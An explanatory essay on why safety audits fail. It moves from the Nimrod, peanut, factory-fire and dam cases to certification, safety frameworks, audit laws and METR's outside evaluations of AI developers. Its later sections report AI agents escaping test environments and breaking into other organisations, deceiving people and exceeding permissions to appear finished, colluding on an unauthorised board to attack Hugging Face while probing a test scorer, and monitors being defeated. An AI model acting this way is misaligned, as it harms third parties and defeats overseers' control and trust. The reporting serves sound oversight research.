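A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government appointed to investigate, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Designers had created this hazard decades earlier by adding ducts and then refuelling equipment to the original aircraft.

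The Nimrod had an up-to-date safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. Preparing it should have revealed the danger, because its purpose was to list every hazard on the aircraft and show how the ministry was controlling each one.

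BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", but presented the work as finished. QinetiQ did not object effectively, and the ministry accepted the result. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have exposed the risk of fire and prevented the accident. He blamed the carelessness on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case seemed like a formality.

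Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that provides assurance when none is warranted. The Nimrod safety case fits the description, since its readers expected it to confirm that the aircraft was safe and did not take its gaps as evidence to the contrary. A review that would reach the same conclusion about a safe aircraft and a dangerous one provides no evidence that an aircraft is safe.

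### Which changes would have exposed the faults

The usual remedies for weak audits would each have helped in some of these cases.

| Change to the audit | Peanut Corporation | Ali Enterprises | Brumadinho | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance notice | Partly: dirt and mould, but not the hidden test results | Probably: locked exits and missing extinguishers | No | No |
| Auditor whom the audited company does not choose | Doubtful: state inspectors missed the contamination too | Doubtful: KiK's audits ended with no fire-safety findings | Probably | Doubtful: the independent adviser let the case through |
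| Auditor's own test of the hazard | Yes: swabs and a check of the roaster | Yes: trying the doors during a shift | No: the engineers already had the figure | Only if somebody had also finished the analysis |
| Somebody obliged to act on bad results already on file | Yes, if the company had to disclose all its tests | Little | Yes | Yes: the open hazards were on record |

No single change would have worked in every case. Unannounced visits would have helped most in Karachi, where managers could apparently prepare the factory in advance, but would have made no difference for the dam or the aircraft. Changing who hires the auditor, which led auditors in Gujarat to report pollution much more honestly, seems most promising for the dam.

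Nestlé sent its own staff to inspect its supplier and then rejected it. KiK hired an outside firm to inspect its supplier and sent the firm back until its reports no longer listed problems. A buyer that is prepared to lose a supplier has more reason to want an audit that finds problems than one that needs the supplier to pass.

The client's choice of scope mattered most in the food case. Customers treated a basic hygiene audit as assurance against salmonella. Powell and colleagues describe this misunderstanding as a gap between the snapshot that auditors provide and the full verification that buyers think they are getting. They add that companies comparing quotes often choose the cheapest, which tends to mean the least time on site. Some contracts set a maximum length for the audit. AIB later introduced a guideline minimum of two days for its inspections, which suggests that some had been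 shorter.

Documents misled people in all four cases, but in different ways. The Peanut Corporation forged them. At Ali Enterprises the certificate may have described conditions that existed only while the auditors were there. The figure for the dam was strong evidence of danger, but the people who read it explained it away. The Nimrod papers showed unfinished work. An expert in detecting forgery would have helped only in the first case. In the last two, a careful outsider with no stake in the answer could have raised the alarm just by reading the documents, much as NRC staff could have done with the photograph of rust at Davis-Besse.

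### Nine failures in 44 accident reports

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for statements about what an audit could have done but did not, such as a claim that a better audit would have found a corroded pipe, and sorted these into nine kinds of failure in four groups.

In the first group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. At Blakely, for example, they listed a risk of cross-contamination but took off few points for it. In the second, known problems kept getting worse because the audit did not prompt anyone to act in time. In the third, people were confused about the audit's purpose and scope, as Kellogg seems to have been. The fourth group includes audits that concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations, paid too little attention to critical hazards, or "failed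 silently" by missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance.

The last kind is probably the most harmful, because a score of 910 out of 1,000 reassures an organisation that might have worried about its safety if it had not been audited.

These findings are about what investigators believe. An investigator who knows that a pipe burst can easily write that a good audit would have caught it, but the auditor had to pick that pipe out of thousands that were sound. Some of the nine failures may therefore be limits of any inspection that look like negligence only in hindsight. Hutchinson and colleagues offer the list as criteria for practitioners to use in examining their own audits, and it is well suited to that.

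Their companion paper, *Audit masquerade*, examines the corrective actions organisations take to close audit findings. It argues that audits provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems, with corrective actions mainly addressing safety paperwork and seldom physical hazards. Bateman, summarising Hutchinson's research for a New Zealand safety magazine, says that audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster.

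In June 2008, Georgia's inspectors recorded that the peanut plant in Blakely had corrected "all objectionable conditions" during their inspection. A fault that staff can fix while the inspector waits is usually small, such as a dirty surface or a missing label. Nobody could have validated the roaster or separated the raw and finished peanuts in an afternoon. When findings are closed quickly, the auditor may have found only the faults that were easy to fix.

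Sometimes the documents do need correcting. If operators are following an out-of-date emergency procedure, rewriting it may save lives. One way to tell useful corrections from cosmetic ones is to ask what staff will do differently as a result. Auditors could record the answer and, with little extra work, check on a later visit whether it happened.

### What the sites without accidents would add

These four audits are well known because a disaster followed each one. They show how an audit can fail, but not how often audits fail or whether audited sites are more dangerous than others. Powell and colleagues describe further food cases, including an Iowa egg producer with a "superior" rating whose eggs made about 2,000 people ill in 2010, but more cases of this kind can't answer those questions either.

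When nearly every site in an industry is audited, most disasters will happen at audited sites even if audits work well. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 food plants are audited and that auditing halves the annual risk of a serious outbreak, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, the audited plants will have 9.5 outbreaks on average and the 50 unaudited plants will have one. About 90 per cent of the outbreaks will come from plants that had passed an audit, even though auditing halved the risk at those plants.

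The same problem affects the study of 44 accident reports. Suppose auditors had noted unresolved maintenance problems at 30 of 40 sites that later had a disaster, and at 96 of 160 similar sites that did not. The warning would have been present at 75 per cent of the disaster sites and 60 per cent of the others, so a site with the warning would be only 1.25 times as likely to have a disaster as the average site. If the average risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the warning raises it to 1.25 in 1,000. Looking only at the disaster sites would make this seem like a missed warning.

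Researchers could make this comparison by matching each site that had a disaster with several similar sites from the same scheme and collecting each site's last audit report before the accident. Readers who did not know which sites had failed would then score the reports for the failures that Hutchinson and colleagues describe. The researchers would also need to know who paid for each audit, how long it took, whether the site had notice, and every finding, because a score of 910 leaves out too much.

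Powell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee over seven years, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the others. A study in Miami-Dade County had similar results. These were government inspections, not private audits, and many cases of food poisoning are never traced to a restaurant, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Even so, these studies are a better test of whether scores predict harm than a list of well-known failures, however long. When Powell and colleagues wrote, nobody had made the same comparison for the scores that private auditors give to food factories.

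Because disasters are so rare, it would also help to measure dangerous conditions at audited sites that have had no accident. After the Karachi fire, SAI announced fire inspections at every SA8000 factory in Pakistan, alongside an investigation covering 17 certified facilities. These were the right sites to examine, but factories that had just heard about the fire had probably unlocked any locked doors. Even if surprise inspectors had found no locked exits at any of the 17, the share of certified factories with locked exits could still have been as high as 16 per cent, by the same calculation used for accident-free years. A few hundred unannounced visits would give a useful estimate of that share.

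Inquiries already publish much of the information that such research needs about sites that failed. Certifiers hold the same kind of records for sites that did not fail, but usually treat them as confidential.

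## Certificates, published documents and required audits at AI developers

Outsiders judging whether an AI developer can operate safely have mostly had to rely on documents. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, hold certificates for their management systems and publish their own safety policies. In September 2026 six large American companies promised to bring in outside auditors, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

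### What an AI management certificate covers

The main certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a policy research institute, the holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. A certified company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The standard's seven clauses of requirements follow the same outline as older standards for quality and information security. An annex lists 38 controls, such as assessing how an AI system might affect people, and the company records which it applies and why it left any out.

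The standard sets no limit on harm and no test that a model must pass. OHSAS 18001 set no limit on injuries either, but researchers could compare the injury records of certified and uncertified workplaces. AI developers have no long public record of comparable incidents, so for now the case for the certificate rests on the idea that well-managed companies are safer. CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

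Certifiers normally audit in two stages. The first is mainly a document review to decide whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, auditors interview staff and sample records to check whether the company follows its own system, much as hospital surveyors do.

Auditors look only at the part of a company that it has put forward for certification. This could be a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, an industry group's guide. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified parts of their AI operations. A developer could certify the team that runs its business chatbot and leave out the researchers who train its next model, or the staff who use that model internally before its release. This might not matter to a customer who only wants the chatbot to handle data responsibly, but anyone worried about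 what happens inside the developer would need to read the scope statement before drawing conclusions from the certificate.

According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company may be able to obtain the certificate "if the business is not yet fully operational", as long as it can show that it has suitable procedures and policies. An auditor has little or no work to sample at such a company, so the certificate would describe its safety capacity on paper but not its measured performance.

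Frontier developers change their models often, and the AIQI Consortium says that no widely adopted standard fully covers whether a model still performs consistently after retraining. An auditor can confirm that a developer monitors for changes in performance, but has no agreed way to test whether the monitoring would catch them.

### Who checks the certifiers

Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and national accreditation bodies vouch for the certifiers. Since 2025, a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what a certifier needs to audit AI management systems. In January 2026 the United Kingdom's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the AI standard, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which also holds Dutch and American accreditation.

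An equivalent of Medicare's second inspections for ISO/IEC 42001 would have a different certifier audit perhaps 50 certified companies without seeing the first report. This would measure how often two competent auditors disagree, which even good rules about competence can't do.

BSI's sales page *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and certification, and describes each as having a distinct purpose. It says that more than 100 organisations are working towards the certificate with BSI. The pre-certification assessment looks much like the mock surveys that CMS will soon restrict hospital accreditors from selling. BSI has a financial reason to want companies to complete the process, though nothing suggests that it passes them because they bought its training.

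The certificate is also little help in choosing between the leading developers, because so many hold it. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, so having the certificate may depend more on a company's size than on its safety.

Two certificate holders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had security incidents in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. These incidents do not prove that the certifiers made a mistake, because a management-system audit does not involve trying to break out of a test environment, and the test environments may have been outside the certified scope. Buyers who took the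 certificate as evidence that the companies could contain their models were relying on an ability the audit had not tested.

### Security reports from accountants

Business customers also commonly ask technology suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, so it comes closer to measuring performance than a policy document does.

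These controls mostly concern who can log in to a system, change its software or read its data. They matter for safety because thieves could steal a dangerous model from a developer with poor access controls. But a company with excellent access controls could still release a model that helps people build weapons.

Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and AIUC, a certifier of AI agents, now pair a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of the agents themselves. Retesting every quarter addresses the problem of findings going out of date, at least for the agents tested, but it does not cover how a developer trains its models or uses them internally.

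### Grading safety frameworks from their text

Developers describe their plans for the most serious risks in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and then did so. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when researchers counted.

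These policies now have some legal weight. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The AI Office reads this framework, which is still a plan written by the company.

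*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each policy received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, where 0 meant no mention and 50 meant moderately detailed treatment with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another the fourth, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies.

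Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest with 8; the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues accept that the benchmark is aspirational, because AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. The scores for auditing are more useful here than the totals.

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
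| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, earned its 90 per cent by promising yearly external audits of its compliance with the framework. SaferAI had helped to write that framework, which the study discloses. G42 ranked third overall in large part because of its score for governance, the area that includes audits and committees. It averaged about 20 per cent over the other three areas, below Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23. Readers can check the published reasoning behind each score for favouritism, but it is not surprising that a framework written with SaferAI's help does well on SaferAI's criteria.

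Anthropic's score of 75 per cent was for a third-party review about once a year, which its framework limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a required report on a model's capabilities without judging whether the report was right. The score applies to a version of the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

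### What a grade for wording leaves out

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes a process. They acknowledge that a company could therefore earn full marks for setting capability thresholds even if the thresholds were too high to be useful, or for committing to outside audits even if it hired an incompetent auditor.

Security scores depend heavily on the length of the description. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its measures to protect models from theft, the highest of the twelve, partly because its framework describes them over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards. Meta scored 10 per cent and xAI zero. Meta may have written less about the subject, so its score does not show that it hardly protects its models.

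A company can also break its written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document reporting a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific capability thresholds. According to the study, Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

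Rankings of AI developers depend on the evidence considered. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers things like published research, gave Meta 5 and DeepMind 20.

The study calculates that a company could score 54 per cent by adopting the strongest provision that any of its peers has published on each criterion. That is three times the median, and it shows that tougher commitments are feasible. But a company that copied the wording and changed nothing else would score the same as one that carried out every provision. On Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, some companies would probably copy provisions without carrying them out once investors and regulators start to read the scores.

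A framework's omissions may be more informative than its promises. A company that already lets outside evaluators publish freely loses little by promising to do so, yet all twelve frameworks scored zero on allowing evaluators to write their reports without interference. That omission pointed to a real dispute, as Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later agreed that one evaluator could publish its findings without a veto, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters story. An omission is weaker evidence where a written promise creates a legal risk, because a company with a good safeguard may still prefer not to commit to it.

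### Promised audits and required audits

Both new American audit duties date from the second half of 2026. On 6 July the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making the state the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an alert from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI).

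| | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the company | the company | the company |
| What the auditor examines | the management system, within the scope the company declares | whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | whether the company substantially complied with the Act, plus its internal controls and governance |
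| Who reads the report | the company; customers see the certificate | a committee of the company's board | state officials; the public gets a summary and a redacted version |
| What follows a bad result | the company must correct the fault to get or keep the certificate | the committee should see that the company fixes the problem | the state can seek civil penalties for violations |

The accord describes four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models for risks such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports.

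The third layer appears to require more than a document review, since an auditor can hardly judge whether a monitoring system detects hacking without testing it. But the accord does not specify how to test, who is qualified to do it or what counts as independence, as the National Law Review points out. It sets no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the results. A company would keep the promise whether it hired specialists to attack its monitoring for three months or had a consultant interview its managers for three days.

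If its six signatories keep their word, the accord would still make most of them set up functions that their published policies hardly mentioned. In the SaferAI study, none of the six scored above 25 per cent for internal audit, and only OpenAI scored well for oversight by a board committee.

The White House announced a timetable on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, the kind of wording for which Stelling and colleagues took off marks.

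Under this timetable the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards it might be expected to audit against. It could use that month to learn how the company works. If it instead helps draft the controls, it will later be assessing its own work, which Desai gives as a reason to doubt an auditor's objectivity.

The voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give some idea of what to expect from the new accord. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, cites an MIT Technology Review finding that companies had made some progress on attacking their own models to find weaknesses, on cybersecurity and on labelling AI-generated content. They had more work to do on publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and on giving outsiders ways to report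 problems. FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments under a new president, and only some explicitly said yes. The companies had made less progress on the promises to give outsiders information, and the new accord asks for very little such information.

### An audit against the company's own promises

The Illinois law is stronger in several ways. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

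The developer hires the auditor, but the law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The Peanut Corporation's auditors had no such right to its positive salmonella tests. Even with this right, an auditor can ask only for materials that it knows or suspects exist.

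According to the law firm Cooley (2026), within 30 days of receiving the report the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and must publish a summary and a redacted version. INPO's reports on nuclear plants, by contrast, stay confidential.

The auditor's findings depend largely on what the developer promised. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and the audit covers that compliance. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards will succeed, and an auditor finds that 3 per cent do. Another promises "robust" safeguards, and 10 per cent of attempts succeed. The auditor would have to report the first developer for a deviation but might well pass the second, even though its model is easier to misuse. In the SaferAI study, no company scored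 above 10 per cent on stating measurable thresholds of this kind.

Fines for breaking a framework could therefore lead developers to write vaguer ones. The Act partly guards against this by specifying what a framework must contain, including defined thresholds for catastrophic risk, and auditors can recommend improvements. How much this helps will depend on how precise the state expects the thresholds to be.

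The fines are small for the companies concerned. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a page from a technology vendor, gives the maximum as $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered and much less for the largest. The risk of becoming known for failing an audit may deter companies more, if readers can tell from the redacted version that they failed.

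Cooley, a law firm that sells help with audits, warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in the process. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows that lawyers will help developers decide what to put in writing before an audit. Auditors who rely on those documents will see a more careful account than those who test the systems or talk to engineers.

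### Qualified auditors, chosen and paid by the client

California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The briefing adds that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation.

Validation would address one of the main complaints about the accord, that anyone can call themselves an auditor. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that validation is not enough, because auditors there also needed technical qualifications and still filed many false reports when the plants chose and paid them. All three schemes in the table leave the choice of auditor to the company.

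The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of pressure on auditors, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The market is also unusually small. An audit firm with three frontier developers as clients may lose a third of its income from this work if one leaves, whereas a hospital accreditor with thousands of clients would lose very little.

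In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and it later presented such work in connection with the accord. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose more than one client if a finding slowed adoption.

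Companies have a good reason to prefer a private auditor to full publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal trade secrets, so a trusted outsider should see it and report conclusions. This argument holds only if readers have grounds to trust the outsider, so who pays and who may publish matter more than they would if anyone could check the evidence.

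Many people who comment on the rules stand to earn money from them. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells the accredited AI assurance she recommends, as Fortune discloses beside her article. She wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and undergo independent quality checks, and she thinks accreditation would help where appropriate. Rules like these would tend to favour established firms such as hers over small groups of researchers who know more about the models. She does say that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each lack something the other has. She also proposes that every report state what the assessor left out. This would cost very little and would have helped the buyers who mistook a basic hygiene audit in Georgia for a check on salmonella.

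The signatories of the accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

The best argument for general audit duties is that, as the National Law Review suggests, a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may go out of date more slowly than a regulation specifying how to build a model. But auditors still need a method, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A yearly audit may describe a model that the developer has since replaced. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developer writes those itself.

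Illinois could eventually find out whether its audits predict critical safety incidents. Developers must report these incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The same agency will therefore hold audit and incident reports for the same companies and could compare them. INPO could make the same comparison for nuclear plants but apparently has not published one. This would take years, because ten developers would produce only 50 audits in five years. Suppose that auditors found material deviations in ten of the 50, and that a critical incident followed within a year in four of those ten, compared with six of the other 40. Even if the findings had no predictive value, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

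## What outside evaluators have found inside AI developers

Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, but outside evaluators have already tested AI developers' unreleased models, read their internal records and, in a few cases, worked in their offices. For years most of this work was about models. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they looked at hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. These tests show what a model can do, but they are little help in judging whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved on the company's own computers, which is closer to what a nuclear peer reviewer looks for.

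METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California, has done much of the published work on the companies themselves. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not seem short of money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Unlike a certifier, who may lose a fee by failing a client, METR can lose only its access, but it can't do most of this work without it.

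### Four developers and one public report

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the AI agents their own staff were using. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission, and whether such a group could survive the company's efforts to stop it. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May.

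Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers. Each also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also used public sources, such as the documents that developers publish with new models, and sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives enough detail to separate what the companies told METR from what it found out for itself.

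| Question | Supplied by the companies | METR's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful things could agents do? | how staff used agents internally | tests on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks |
| Motive: would agents try? | incidents that the companies reported in private | cheating that METR caught in its own tasks |
| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | how the models were built and trained, how monitoring worked | tests of models without written reasoning, experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be, and three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring |

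METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A reviewer could have learned part of this from company documents. Internal records would have shown how much engineering the agents did, and METR found that they could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks. But the reassuring half of the conclusion depends partly on the agents being poor at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, which a company's files would show only if the company had run the right tests. METR ran its own tests, including an open-ended task to hack METR's infrastructure.

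The evidence on motive is more mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. A document review would have found only the incidents that a company had noticed and logged. METR also saw only those incidents, apart from the cheating in its own tests. It says it knows of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents took egregious action to gain long-term power, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the companies were looking for such cases and reported them. A list of incidents also cannot show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the tasks that went well.

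In assessing safeguards, METR relied on one statement from the companies that it could hardly check. Monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and the companies stated that they had not deliberately trained their models to make this reasoning look legible. Such training would make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. METR did confirm by testing that models need written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes it more likely that a monitor will see something useful. But on the question of training, METR had much the same evidence as a reviewer who read the companies' statement in a policy document.

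By contrast, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found fixable flaws in its monitoring that no policy document would have revealed. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher defeated some of the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors can read a model's reasoning and could not read the researcher's notes.

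### Who decided what the public could read

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose in its public report, but they had no right to approve that report as a whole. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

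The companies could have parts of their own information removed from METR's report or made anonymous. METR mentioned this in the report only if it thought a removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It says the companies removed a number of interesting details without the report mentioning it.

Any company could also have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its information. By METR's account of the order of work, a company could have read its private report before deciding. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth developer took part and dropped out. METR plans a similar exercise for late 2026, and if one of the four companies is missing from it, outsiders wouldn't know why under the same rule.

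METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so its findings would be of little help to an insurer or customer choosing between Google and Meta. A reader who commented on the summary concluded that METR needs the companies more than they need METR. That was probably true in the spring, but it may be less true since September, when the White House accord gave six large developers a reason to want a credible evaluator.

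These limits probably affected the detail more than the conclusion. METR published that agents at some of the world's largest technology companies could plausibly run without permission, which no company would have wanted publicised. However, a rule that lets participants leave quietly would matter most if the findings about one company were much worse than those about the others.

### A document review that found a weak argument

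Reviewing a company's documents can be useful if the reviewer is allowed to disagree with them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, using some unpublished material from Anthropic, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

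Anthropic planned changes in response to outside comments or for its own reasons, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took them into account. This second review still found that Anthropic's argument overlooked an important possibility, that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. It also cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used.

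The reviewers found these faults in an argument, without having to attack a computer system, much as a careful reader might have found the hazards that the Nimrod safety case had not finished analysing. The review was valuable because METR knew the subject, could see some of the evidence behind the text and was free to publish a negative verdict.

METR's verdict shows that an outsider should not have relied on Anthropic's report as proof that the models were safe. It does not estimate how dangerous they were, because a poor argument can still have a true conclusion.

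METR has since reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. It published these reviews on 20 October and 5 November. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development worried people in the field, some of whom are calling for new regulation.

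### Six days to investigate a break-in

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, who was working for METR under contract.

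METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first offered two days and then invited them back twice, which let them fill gaps in their data. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

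The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A reviewer who read only the test plan would have concluded that the agents were isolated. The evidence that they weren't was in OpenAI's logs, and someone had to look for it there.

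The investigators also revised the explanation for the agents' part in the attack. When OpenAI first disclosed it, the technology site The Decoder summarised the company's account as agents breaking in to steal the solutions to a test. After studying the agents' reasoning, the investigators thought that most of the effort had gone into understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked. The two motives call for somewhat different remedies, because an agent that is anxious about how it will be marked may still look for a way to find out even if the company locks up the answers.

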